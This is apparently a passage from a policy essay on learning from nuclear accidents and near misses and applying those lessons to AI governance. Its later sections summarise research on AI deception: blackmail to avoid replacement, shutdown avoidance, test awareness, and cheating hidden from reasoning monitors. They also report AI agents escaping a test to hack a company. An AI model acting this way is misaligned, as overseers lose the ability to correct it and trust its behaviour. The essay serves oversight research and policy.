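The mistake probably did less harm to safety than one would expect. Soviet engineers knew what was wrong with the rods and began modifying the remaining RBMKs soon after the accident, years before INSAG revised its account. INSAG's first report also gave the industry the idea of "safety culture", the habits and priorities that lead an organisation to take safety seriously. That idea proved useful even in countries with quite different reactors. But if the only people able to fix the design had been foreigners relying on INSAG, the repairs could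 have been delayed by six years.

### Eight years to a safety convention

Governments had discussed binding safety standards for reactors since the 1960s, and some asked for them again in September 1986, but they settled for smaller steps. In notes the UK government has since released, a British official recorded that the IAEA wanted to add $2 million to its $6 million safety budget and create about 15 posts. In 1988 the agency approved revised voluntary standards.

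Talks on a treaty started only after a conference in September 1991. A group of experts met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994, and governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994. It took this long because a binding standard could force a country to rebuild its reactors or close them. Some states wanted the treaty to cover radioactive waste and research reactors, but after long argument the negotiators limited it to civil power plants on land.

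The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* is mild and has no penalties. In the preamble, member states committed themselves to fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards", and they called it an "incentive" convention. Every three years, each member writes a report on its own plants, the others read it and send questions, and they all meet to discuss the answers.

In some ways this worked better than the sceptics expected. About three times as many delegates came to the second meeting, in 2002, as to the first in 1999. Many governments began publishing their reports, along with the questions and answers. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined.

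But the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA also report that at the 2005 meeting the members found everyone present in compliance. The convention requires an effective separation between the regulator and anyone who promotes nuclear power. Japan was a member, and its regulator was part of the economics ministry, which promoted nuclear power, until after Fukushima.

Chernobyl may not fully explain the convention either. The collapse of communist governments from 1989 gave Western experts their first good look at old Soviet-built reactors in Eastern Europe, and what they saw alarmed them. Their alarm fits the timing of the talks better than the 1986 accident does.

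### Fukushima and the declaration of 2015

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had prepared its Fukushima Daiichi plant, on the coast of north-eastern Japan, for a tsunami about 6 metres high. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake caused one roughly 14 metres high. The water flooded the backup generators and switchboards, the plant lost its cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

In 2002 a government research body had estimated a 20 per cent chance within thirty years of a large tsunami earthquake somewhere along the trench off Japan's northeast coast. TEPCO's engineers applied this forecast to Fukushima in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the method and asked a society of civil engineers to study it further. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake. Geologists had separately traced sand that a huge tsunami carried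 far inland in 869. There had also been a precursor in France, where a storm in December 1999 flooded the Blayais plant and disabled some of its safety equipment.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge TEPCO too harshly. A Tokyo court acquitted three of its former executives in 2019, partly because it did not consider the 2002 forecast reliable enough to require them to shut the plant. Any large company probably has worrying calculations in its files about events that never happened. Still, moving some generators uphill would have cost little compared with closing the plant, and TEPCO could have justified it without being certain about the forecast.

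The practical response was quick. European regulators and many others assessed on paper how well their plants would withstand extreme floods, earthquakes and long power cuts, and ordered improvements. IAEA members endorsed an action plan in September 2011. Japan set up a new, independent regulator a year later.

Changing the treaty was harder. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a new paragraph for the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Under it, designers would have to aim to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the plant, and the same aims "shall also be applied to existing plants". In April 2014 a two-thirds majority voted to hold a conference on the proposal. Russia and the United States opposed it, diplomats told Reuters (*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Opponents argued that the amendment would stall in national parliaments, according to The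 Japan Times' version of the story (2015).

The conference met in Vienna for one day, 9 February 2015. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that the members saw no chance of consensus on the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. For new plants, the declaration has much the same aim as the amendment. For existing plants, governments should make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable", which leaves them a lot of room to reject expensive changes. Members also promised to cover these principles in their regular reports.

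The Swiss regulator, ENSI, called this a success in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. The success was only partial, because the proposal was meant mainly for old plants. The European Union had already put a similar aim into a binding directive in July 2014, so states that wanted a stronger rule could agree on one.

Opponents did have a point about ratification. Two-thirds of the members could have adopted the amendment by vote, but it would have taken effect only after three-quarters had ratified it, and only for the countries that ratified. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the conference, warned against ending up with a "two tiered, two speed" system. Members of the ozone treaty avoid this problem because they can tighten existing limits without ratification. The safety convention has no such procedure, so an amendment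 based on the lessons of Fukushima had to be ratified like a new treaty.

### Reporting, peer review and the event scale

The nuclear industry also learns between major accidents. Blandford and May point out in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* that less severe incidents have received much less attention than the three major accidents but have sometimes taught operators a great deal.

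The incident reporting system set up in 1983, which the IAEA now runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, collects some of these. A coordinator in each participating country picks out events that others could learn from and sends in an account of what failed, why, and what the plant did about it. Reporting is voluntary, and only specialists in the participating countries can read the accounts, which makes plants more willing to be frank. Under the IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*, an operator should also study events at other plants and apply the lessons to its own. Babcock & Wilcox's customers could not do this in 1978 because nobody had told them which events to study.

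Operators' associations work more directly. INPO sends a team to watch a plant operate for a couple of weeks. The team includes engineers from rival companies, who know where people cut corners. The plant gets a confidential grade, which is shared with the chief executives of the other companies. A poor grade can raise the plant's insurance premium. After Chernobyl, operators from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989 to do similar reviews worldwide, though without the same financial pressure.

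Power companies accept peer review because a serious accident at one plant threatens the business of all of them. AI companies would have the same motive only if they expected the public and regulators to punish the whole industry for one company's failure. The weakness of peer review is that outsiders can't see the results, so they have to trust that a bad grade leads to repairs.

The third instrument is the International Nuclear Event Scale, which the two agencies introduced in 1990. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each step is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one before. The scale gives officials a quick way to tell the public how serious an event is, but it is a poor record of past events. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) found scores for only 72 of the 174 events it studied, and for only a fifth of those in North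 America. The IAEA does not publish a full history of scores.

They also compared the scores with the cost of each event. Each step up the scale went with about 2.7 times the damage, rather than ten times, and level 3 events did not clearly cost less than level 4 events. To fit the pattern, Fukushima would have needed a score between 10 and 11. The comparison is a little unfair because the scale was never meant to measure money, but the scores also matched the amount of radiation released rather badly. Anyone designing a severity scale for AI incidents should probably decide first whether it is for informing the public or for statistics.

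### Did the risk fall?

Wheatley and colleagues collected events from 1946 to 2014 in which someone died or property damage reached $50,000. For each event, they added up the costs of repairs, clean-up, evacuation, lost power, fines and claims, counting $6 million per death. For most of the analysis they used only events that cost at least $20 million in 2013 prices, since smaller ones often go unreported. They divided each year's number of events by the number of operating reactors and fitted a model in which the rate could rise or fall over time.

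The rate of events per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped noticeably around the time of Chernobyl, and then stayed roughly flat. The small further decline after 1986 was not statistically significant. By 2014 the rate was between 0.002 and 0.003 events per reactor per year, or about one event a year for the 388 reactors counted.

Severity changed at a different time. Before 1980 the median event cost $283 million, and afterwards it cost $77 million. But the worst events became much worse. After 1980 the costs fit a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event costs more than *x* million dollars is

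P(cost > *x*) = (*x* / 20)^−0.55

On this curve, an event ten times as expensive is only about three and a half times as rare. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the damage from all 174 events. The next very large accident could completely change the average cost of an event, so that average is almost meaningless.

Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the changes after Three Mile Island reduced moderate accidents but did not prevent extreme ones. They saw a similar pattern in the radiation data, where the four largest releases were far bigger than the smaller ones would suggest, as if accidents escalate out of control once they pass a certain point. This radiation pattern rests on four events, and one of them is Three Mile Island, where most of the release was gas that did little harm.

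There are other explanations for the lower median. Companies may have reported more small accidents after 1979, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge. They also found their events by searching English-language sources, which probably cover the Soviet Union before Gorbachev badly. The drop in the rate around 1986 is hard to credit to Chernobyl alone, because most of the world's reactors were of a different type from Chernobyl's RBMK, and the fixes to the RBMK did not apply to them.

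The forecasts are even less certain. A 2015 forecast put the chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima at 50 per cent within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, used 216 events and gave a range of 60 to 150 years.

Rose and Sweeting (2016) counted only accidents in which a core melted. They estimated one for every 3,704 years of reactor operation and found little or no sign of learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. But such accidents are so rare that even considerable learning would be hard to detect. Even if the accident rate had not fallen, about 400 reactors would have about a 22 per cent chance of running for fourteen years without a core melt, as happened after Fukushima. Rejecting the old rate at the usual 5 per cent level would take about 28 years without one.

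More common events give a better measure. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied unplanned outages at American plants. Most of these begin with a scram, a sudden shutdown of the reactor, which puts great stress on the equipment and so makes a serious accident more likely. They used a Cox model, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. It estimates the chance that a plant which is still running will stop in the next short period, and how far various factors raise or lower that chance:

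*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βx*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the ordinary risk after *t* days of running, and *x* could be 0 before the Three Mile Island accident and 1 after it. If *β* were −0.3, for example, the risk after the accident would be about 26 per cent lower. The researchers found that the risk of unplanned outages fell after Three Mile Island.

Plants achieved at least some of this by shutting down for longer. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment in which regulation suddenly became stricter and stayed that way. Planned shutdowns for refuelling took about 8 weeks before the accident and more than 14 weeks afterwards. Longer maintenance reduces the risk of breakdowns, so fewer unplanned outages might mean that operators had learned something, or just that regulators made them spend more time on repairs. Which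 explanation is right hardly matters for safety, but it does matter for deciding what to copy. All American plants also faced the new rules at once, so there is no untreated group to compare them with.

### Which changes count as learning?

The international changes pass the three-part test to different degrees.

| Change | Delay | Beliefs | Rules or practice | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting system, 1983 | 4 years after Three Mile Island | Members agreed that plants should share experience | Voluntary practice that has lasted | Probably the accident |
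| Notification and assistance treaties, 1986 | 5 months after Chernobyl | Members agreed that an accident anywhere concerns everyone | Binding | The accident, with text from earlier guidelines |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | 8 years after Chernobyl | Members accepted an international responsibility for safety | Binding but general | The accident and the opening of Eastern Europe |
| Vienna Declaration, 2015 | 4 years after Fukushima | Members endorsed the aim of preventing long-term contamination | Not binding, though members report on it | The accident |

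The two 1986 treaties are the clearest case of institutional learning, while the 2015 declaration is closer to a change of belief that did not become a rule. All four are simple learning in Nye's sense, in which the means change but the goals do not. The IAEA continued both to promote nuclear power and to oversee its safety, and no member asked it to choose between them. Germany did change its goal after Fukushima, deciding on its own to close its reactors.

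None of the three precursors led to an international change by itself. That may be partly because successes go unrecorded. If an operator reads a report about a stuck valve and replaces its own in time, there is no accident to investigate.

Researchers would need to track specific kinds of failure to find out whether the industry learns more from accidents than it would have learned anyway, because both accidents and steady improvement would lower the overall failure rate. Three Mile Island, for example, drew attention to relief valves and misleading gauges but had much less to do with leaking steam pipes. If valve failures halved in the next five years while pipe leaks fell by a fifth, the accident would be a likely reason for the difference. Steady improvement would explain the decline about as well as the accident if both fell by a third.

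The records would have to start several years before the accident and use the same definitions throughout, because people report more after a scare. Unplanned shutdowns are a useful measure, since a plant can't easily hide one from the electricity grid. If researchers also knew when each plant made each change, they could compare plants that altered their valves early with those that did so late, and separate the effect of the new valve from that of longer maintenance.

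A similar comparison could test whether small warnings are enough. For incidents that members shared through the reporting system but never made the news, researchers could check whether the same failure became rarer at plants whose staff had read the report than at plants whose staff had not. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency hold more than forty years of these reports and could let independent researchers use them with plant names removed.

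## Can institutions read small warnings correctly and in time?

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show quickly whether reactors are getting safer, and people hope an AI catastrophe will never happen. Institutions that want to learn about AI risk in advance therefore have to rely on small failures and near misses. They can learn a great deal from these, but only under conditions that AI does not yet meet.

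### What four incidents could tell an official

Suppose officials initially think a technology is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, or safe, with a 0.1 per cent chance. Ten years then pass without a disaster.

A dangerous technology would get through those ten years with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599. For a safe one the figure is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.990. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the technology is dangerous:

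0.599 / (0.599 + 0.990) ≈ 0.38

So a quiet decade only lowers the probability from 50 to about 38 per cent.

Precursors are much more informative. Suppose a dangerous technology produces four a year on average and a safe one produces one. If precursors occur independently of each other, the chance of seeing exactly *n* in a year when the average is *m* is

P(*n*) = e^−*m* × *m*^*n* / *n*!

The probability of four precursors in one year is then about 0.195 if the technology is dangerous and 0.015 if it is safe. Officials who start from equal odds should conclude that it is dangerous with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.015), or about 93 per cent. If they start from the 38 per cent that remained after ten quiet years, they should still reach 89 per cent.

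| Precursors in one year | Probability that the technology is dangerous, starting from 50 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 93% |

It would take about fifty years without a disaster to shift the odds as far in the other direction.

However, the result depends heavily on what counts as a precursor. An official who counts only failures that reached the public might find one and conclude that the danger is 17 per cent likely, while a colleague who also counts failures in company tests might find four and conclude that it is 93 per cent likely. Both calculations are correct, but the predicted counts of four and one can apply to only one of their definitions. If officials choose the definition after seeing the incidents, they can get almost any answer they want.

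Better reporting causes a similar error. Suppose the predictions assumed that companies report half of all precursors, and a new law makes them report every one. A dangerous technology should now produce eight reports a year, and a safe one should produce two. Four reports in a year are then slightly more likely from a safe technology than from a dangerous one, so they lower the probability of danger from 50 to 39 per cent, whereas an official who forgot about the law would calculate that it had risen to 93 per cent.

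The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's assessment body, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The number rose because AI models had found flaws that people had missed for years, not because the browser had become worse.

The formula also assumes incidents are independent. If four companies use the same faulty model and all four report a failure, the evidence is closer to one incident than to four.

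*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains why nobody can yet supply the predicted rates for AI. A drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and can confirm it with a laboratory test. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such cases. Many possible harms from frontier AI have not happened, and analysts have not imagined some of them. An estimate based only on past incidents leaves out all of these harms.

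Making insurers price severe AI risks could help institutions read small warnings. Carpenter and colleagues would have one team write the scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be, so that the underwriters are less likely to overestimate a scenario's probability because it is vivid. They largely accept that the estimates would still be guesses, but the exercise would at least make officials decide which warning signs to look for before they start counting them.

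### How people judge a lucky escape

People often don't see a near miss as bad news, although it counts as bad news in the calculation. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to success in one version of the story, failure in another, and a near miss in a third, where only chance prevented failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager who failed.

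In further experiments, participants who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option more often than those who didn't. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. This suggests that officials could accept an expert panel's correct estimate of the probability of failure and still take the risk.

The same researchers found similar behaviour with hurricanes. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who had information about past near misses were less likely to protect themselves, for instance by buying flood insurance. This held for both the general public and people with a particular interest in natural disasters. The effect depends a good deal on the details of the near miss. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and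 Tinsley (2015) gave people facing a hurricane one of three backgrounds: an earlier near miss with no damage, a near miss with obvious signs of harm, or no information about earlier storms. Those told of the harmless near miss took the fewest precautions, and they were more optimistic than the others but no fonder of risk.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who write AI incident reports could use this finding. Officials would probably respond differently to "the monitoring system stopped the agent" than to "one working password stood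 between the agent and the power grid", though both might describe the same event.

These experiments are limited because they mostly asked people about imaginary situations. Feeling safer after a near miss is also not always a mistake, since a house that has stood through three storms may be strong. Dillon's *Close encounters* also describes a field study that found contrary evidence. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed them. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions.

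Warnings also lose their effect over time. People surveyed in Florida and Texas put the chance of hurricane damage and injury at about 9 per cent during periods without storms, and at 13 to 16 per cent while storms were active, according to *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior*. Estimates were low between storms even though major hurricanes had recently hit neighbouring states.

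It is less clear how groups interpret near misses. Dillon asks which interpretation would prevail if some decision-makers came away from a near miss feeling resilient and others vulnerable, and leaves the question for future research. This is probably the most important question for a multilateral body. After an AI agent escapes and someone catches it, the government of the country where the developer is based has every reason to say the safeguards worked, while the government of the country whose servers it entered will say they failed.

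### Why nuclear weapons units kept quiet

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories of dangerous organisations. One is that an organisation can avoid nearly all serious accidents if its leaders put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that complex systems with tightly linked parts will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. American nuclear forces had never caused an accidental war or an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support the first theory. But Sagan read declassified records and interviewed people who had served in those forces, and he found many more close calls than the official history suggested.

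Several false alarms happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba because someone had loaded a test tape that simulated one. The same kind of mistake happened in November 1979, when data from a training exercise appeared on the main American warning screens as a large Soviet attack.

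Sagan thought incentives explained much of this failure to learn. Operators who reported their own errors risked punishment, so they had a reason to stay quiet if nobody else had noticed. Commanders wanted to protect their units' reputations, and because the causes of a close call were often unclear, they could blame one careless person or praise the safeguards. Secrecy then kept other units from hearing about the incident. As a result, the information that reached senior leaders was too reassuring, especially about the problems they most needed to understand.

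Outsiders still have trouble counting these events. The Pentagon's list of nuclear weapons accidents contains errors and omits important cases, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Can't Trust Gov. Figures About Nuke Close Calls* (2023), and the official definition is so loose that there may be hundreds more. Chatham House argues that secrecy hinders accountability and learning, and gives the United States some credit for being more open than other nuclear powers. After US Air Force crews mishandled six nuclear warheads in 2007, the service changed its procedures and began putting placards on stored weapons. But the news had leaked to the press within days, so the service's openness was not entirely voluntary.

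Optimists can fairly answer Sagan that something stopped every one of these incidents, sometimes an alert officer and sometimes a second radar. A good record of a near miss should therefore list the safeguards that worked as well as those that failed. But nobody had planned to rely on an officer in a car.

Governments have much the same problem with AI companies. The UN panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It adds that developers usually can't see how people use models that anyone can download, so some failures will not appear in any company's records.

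### Turning near misses into evidence

The American nuclear regulator judges a near miss by what could have happened. It began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after a group of outside experts recommended closer study of small failures. Analysts start with the equipment that failed in an event at a plant, then use the normal failure rates of everything else to calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged.

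Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators does not start. The other generator works and nothing happens. If that generator fails 3 per cent of the time, and operators would fail to restore power in time in one such case out of ten, the chance of core damage was

0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003

or 3 in 1,000. The regulator generally counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor at one in a thousand. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but the programme put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

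This method addresses the bias that Dillon and Tinsley found, because the harmless outcome does not enter the calculation. But analysts have to know how an accident would unfold. The multiplication above assumes that the generator and the operators fail independently, which would be badly wrong if a flood disabled everything at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

AI safety researchers don't have comparable failure rates, but they could borrow the structure. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide a possible catastrophe into an initial failure, its spread, people's failure to intervene and the failure to recover. They insist on separate evidence for each step and assign no probabilities. An investigator could use these steps to record how far an incident got, what stopped it and whether anyone had planned that. With fifty such records, analysts might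 know which barriers fail most often, even if they still couldn't estimate the chance of a disaster.

Aviation found a way to get people to report close calls. On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly cleared the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

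The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the contents. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) recommended the system as a model for handling near misses in AI.

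The reports are useful for discovering new problems, but they are a poor measure of how common those problems are, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. That share also changes with management. According to Design World, an engineering magazine, a study of unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. An AI company that starts to take safety seriously may therefore report more incidents than a careless rival, and a regulator that ranks companies by their number of reports would then penalise the more careful company.

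Pilots also have a better reason to be honest than AI developers do, because they are on board the plane. An AI company's staff would suffer in a global catastrophe like everyone else, but a single concealed incident probably won't hurt them.

### How much changes in a year

Even an accurate report can arrive too late. In July 2026 the UN panel wrote that, according to one study, "the length of certain software tasks" that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. News coverage broadened the claim. Le Poidevin, for example, reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling at that rate.

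The panel's chart uses a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives systems software and research tasks and times how long human experts take to do them. A system's score is how long experts take on tasks that the system has about a 50% chance of completing. The score does not show how long the system itself works, how well it does at other kinds of work, or how dangerous it is. On this measure, capabilities doubled about every 6.6 months until October 2024 and about every 4.6 months after that.

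If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. That factor is 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and eight for four months. The next report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. In the ten months between the preliminary report and the next one, task length would grow by a factor of roughly three to six.

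Forecasts have gone out of date faster than that. The International AI Safety Report published in early 2026 used a doubling time of seven months and suggested that systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. By July the UN panel expected systems to complete tasks of days or weeks "soon". By the end of 2026 the best systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

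International institutions have occasionally kept up with a pace like this. Governments adopted the nuclear notification treaty five months after Chernobyl, or about one doubling. But revising the health regulations took ten years. AI could speed up the reading of research, although that is seldom what delays a treaty. The panel cites evidence that AI cuts the effort of screening research papers by about 60 per cent in some settings.

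An institution that starts with a large enough margin can move more slowly than the technology. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, and point out that neither has an agreed measure. The gap can widen while existing safeguards remain adequate, and it can already be unsafe even if it isn't widening. The doubling time is therefore good evidence that a rule tied to particular capabilities will need frequent revision, but governments can't use it to estimate how much time they have left.

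### Acting too late or on too little

The UN panel, like the International AI Safety Report, describes an "evidence dilemma". By the time policymakers have clear evidence, it may be too late to act on it. For example, a company may have already released a dangerous model that nobody can recall. When the panel launched its report, António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

Critics of early regulation worry that a rule based on weak evidence may target a harm that was never going to happen, while delaying useful products and taking attention from real dangers. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, and may then defend a useless rule because it keeps competitors out.

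In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and infected several others. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and that autumn the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people. No pandemic came, but several hundred of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the programme in December. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision, when they could have produced and stored it while they watched for more cases.

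Reassuring evidence can also be weak. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 RAND study in which teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with help from a language model. The model made little appreciable difference. This was useful information about the models of the time, but Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have arrived at a deadlier plan or found another way to cause mass harm. Both reassuring and alarming results need a date after which they are no longer treated as current.

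The choice becomes easier if officials compare costs. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *L* the loss that a measure would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking, on average, if

*p* × *L* > *C*

The formula shows that how much evidence is enough depends on the action it is meant to justify. A duty to report incidents might cost 1 per cent of the loss it could help to prevent, so it makes sense if the danger is more than 1 per cent likely. A ban that costs half as much as the disaster needs a probability above 50 per cent. The officials who had reached 38 per cent after ten quiet years should therefore adopt the duty but not the ban. The formula won't end the argument, because people will disagree enormously about the loss, *L*, when the disaster could be irreversible.

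On the whole, this favours acting early with measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and likely to produce better evidence, such as reporting duties and independent tests. Governments should also check whether these measures work. The panel found dozens of instruments for governing AI already in use and noted that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured.

### Would an AI catastrophe come with a warning?

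All of this assumes that there will be small failures to learn from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that assumption in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what its developers want, and is capable enough to understand that they will correct it or shut it down if they find out. It then has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to succeed. Bostrom called the later change in its behavior a "treacherous turn". The system only has to be able to plan and have a goal that it can achieve better by waiting; it does not need to be conscious or hate anyone.

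In the earlier calculation, a dangerous system would then produce no more precursors than a safe one. Officials could not use the number of incidents to tell the two apart, so their estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous would stay at 50 per cent however many years passed without an incident.

One argument for expecting warnings is that developers build many systems of gradually increasing ability. Deception is difficult because a system has to predict what its developers will check, keep its story consistent and judge correctly when it could avoid detection. Weaker systems with the same flaws as later ones should therefore attempt deception before they can do it well, and get caught. Millions of copies are also in use in situations that no developer has planned for, so even a rare lapse should show up somewhere. Finally, many routes to catastrophe start with human criminals,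 who usually make smaller attempts first.

People will therefore get warnings if AI systems begin to misbehave long before they can hide it. They may get few warnings, or none they can use, if systems learn to hide misbehaviour first or within a few months of starting to misbehave.

So far, visible failures have come before any catastrophe, as evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows. The UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that researchers increasingly observe deception in practice. Failures have also happened outside the laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is therefore no longer plausible that there will be no warnings of any kind.

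But the panel also reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes a good result harder to interpret. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, put models from several companies in a fictional office where they learned that someone planned to replace them. Many resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 55 per cent of cases when it stated that the situation was real, but in only 7 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not control what the model believed, so this is a correlation. The scenario also left the model few other options. Even so, the difference suggests that a test can make a system look safer than it is.

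A company that trains a model against every visible sign of bad behaviour may also be removing its own warnings of a problem. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a model penalised for writing down its intention to cheat could go on cheating without writing it down.

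Detection looks somewhat more promising. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer does, failed. Outside inspectors usually have access closer to the fourth team's.

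The evidence supports parts of both arguments. Current systems produce warning signs, but some of the methods for reading them are becoming less reliable. It would be a mistake to conclude from the failures so far that the next generation will fail as openly, or from the signs of concealment that today's systems are secretly waiting for an opportunity.

Two kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement. Independent researchers could compare how each new model behaves in tests and in similar situations in real use. If misbehaviour falls in both, the model has probably become safer, but if it falls only in tests, the tests no longer show how the model behaves in real use. National AI institutes could also repeat the hidden-goal exercise with every generation of models. If auditors keep finding the planted goals as models become more capable, governments would have more reason to expect usable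 warnings. If auditors find fewer of them, governments would know before they had to rely on auditors in a real case.

Both sides could also write down what they expect. People who believe that weaker systems fail first should expect clumsy attempts that become more serious as systems improve. Those who expect concealment should predict that test results will improve while investigators trace later incidents to models that had passed every test. These predictions could be checked properly only if companies reported incidents under one definition and kept records of retired models.

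A future system might hide its goals too well for any auditor to find them. Governments that take that possibility seriously can't base all their triggers for action on incidents. Some triggers would have to depend on what a system can do, such as break into well-defended networks without help, even if it has never done so outside a test.

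## What international bodies did after the AI incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was a nearly ideal warning because it was real, fairly well documented and limited in its harm. Several international bodies responded within three months. How much they learned depends on what they believed before the break-in became public.

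### What the UN panel and governments believed beforehand

In May, the Millennium Project (2026), a network of futures researchers, published a note from Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. He wrote that the panel's members worried much more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and that some were pushing back against subjects they considered hypothetical. He expected the panel's report to mention deception by AI systems, but not loss of control as a plausible consequence.

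The preliminary report of 1 July went further than Bengio had expected. According to Business Standard (2026), the panel's concerns include losing control of increasingly autonomous and deceptive systems. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quotes the finding that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions. Either the sceptics gave way during drafting or Bengio had misjudged them. The panel had described the danger in writing before the break-in became public.

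The panel writes its reports for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva that July. The meeting seems to have settled little. At the end of September, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) still said that governments and companies lacked consensus on the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

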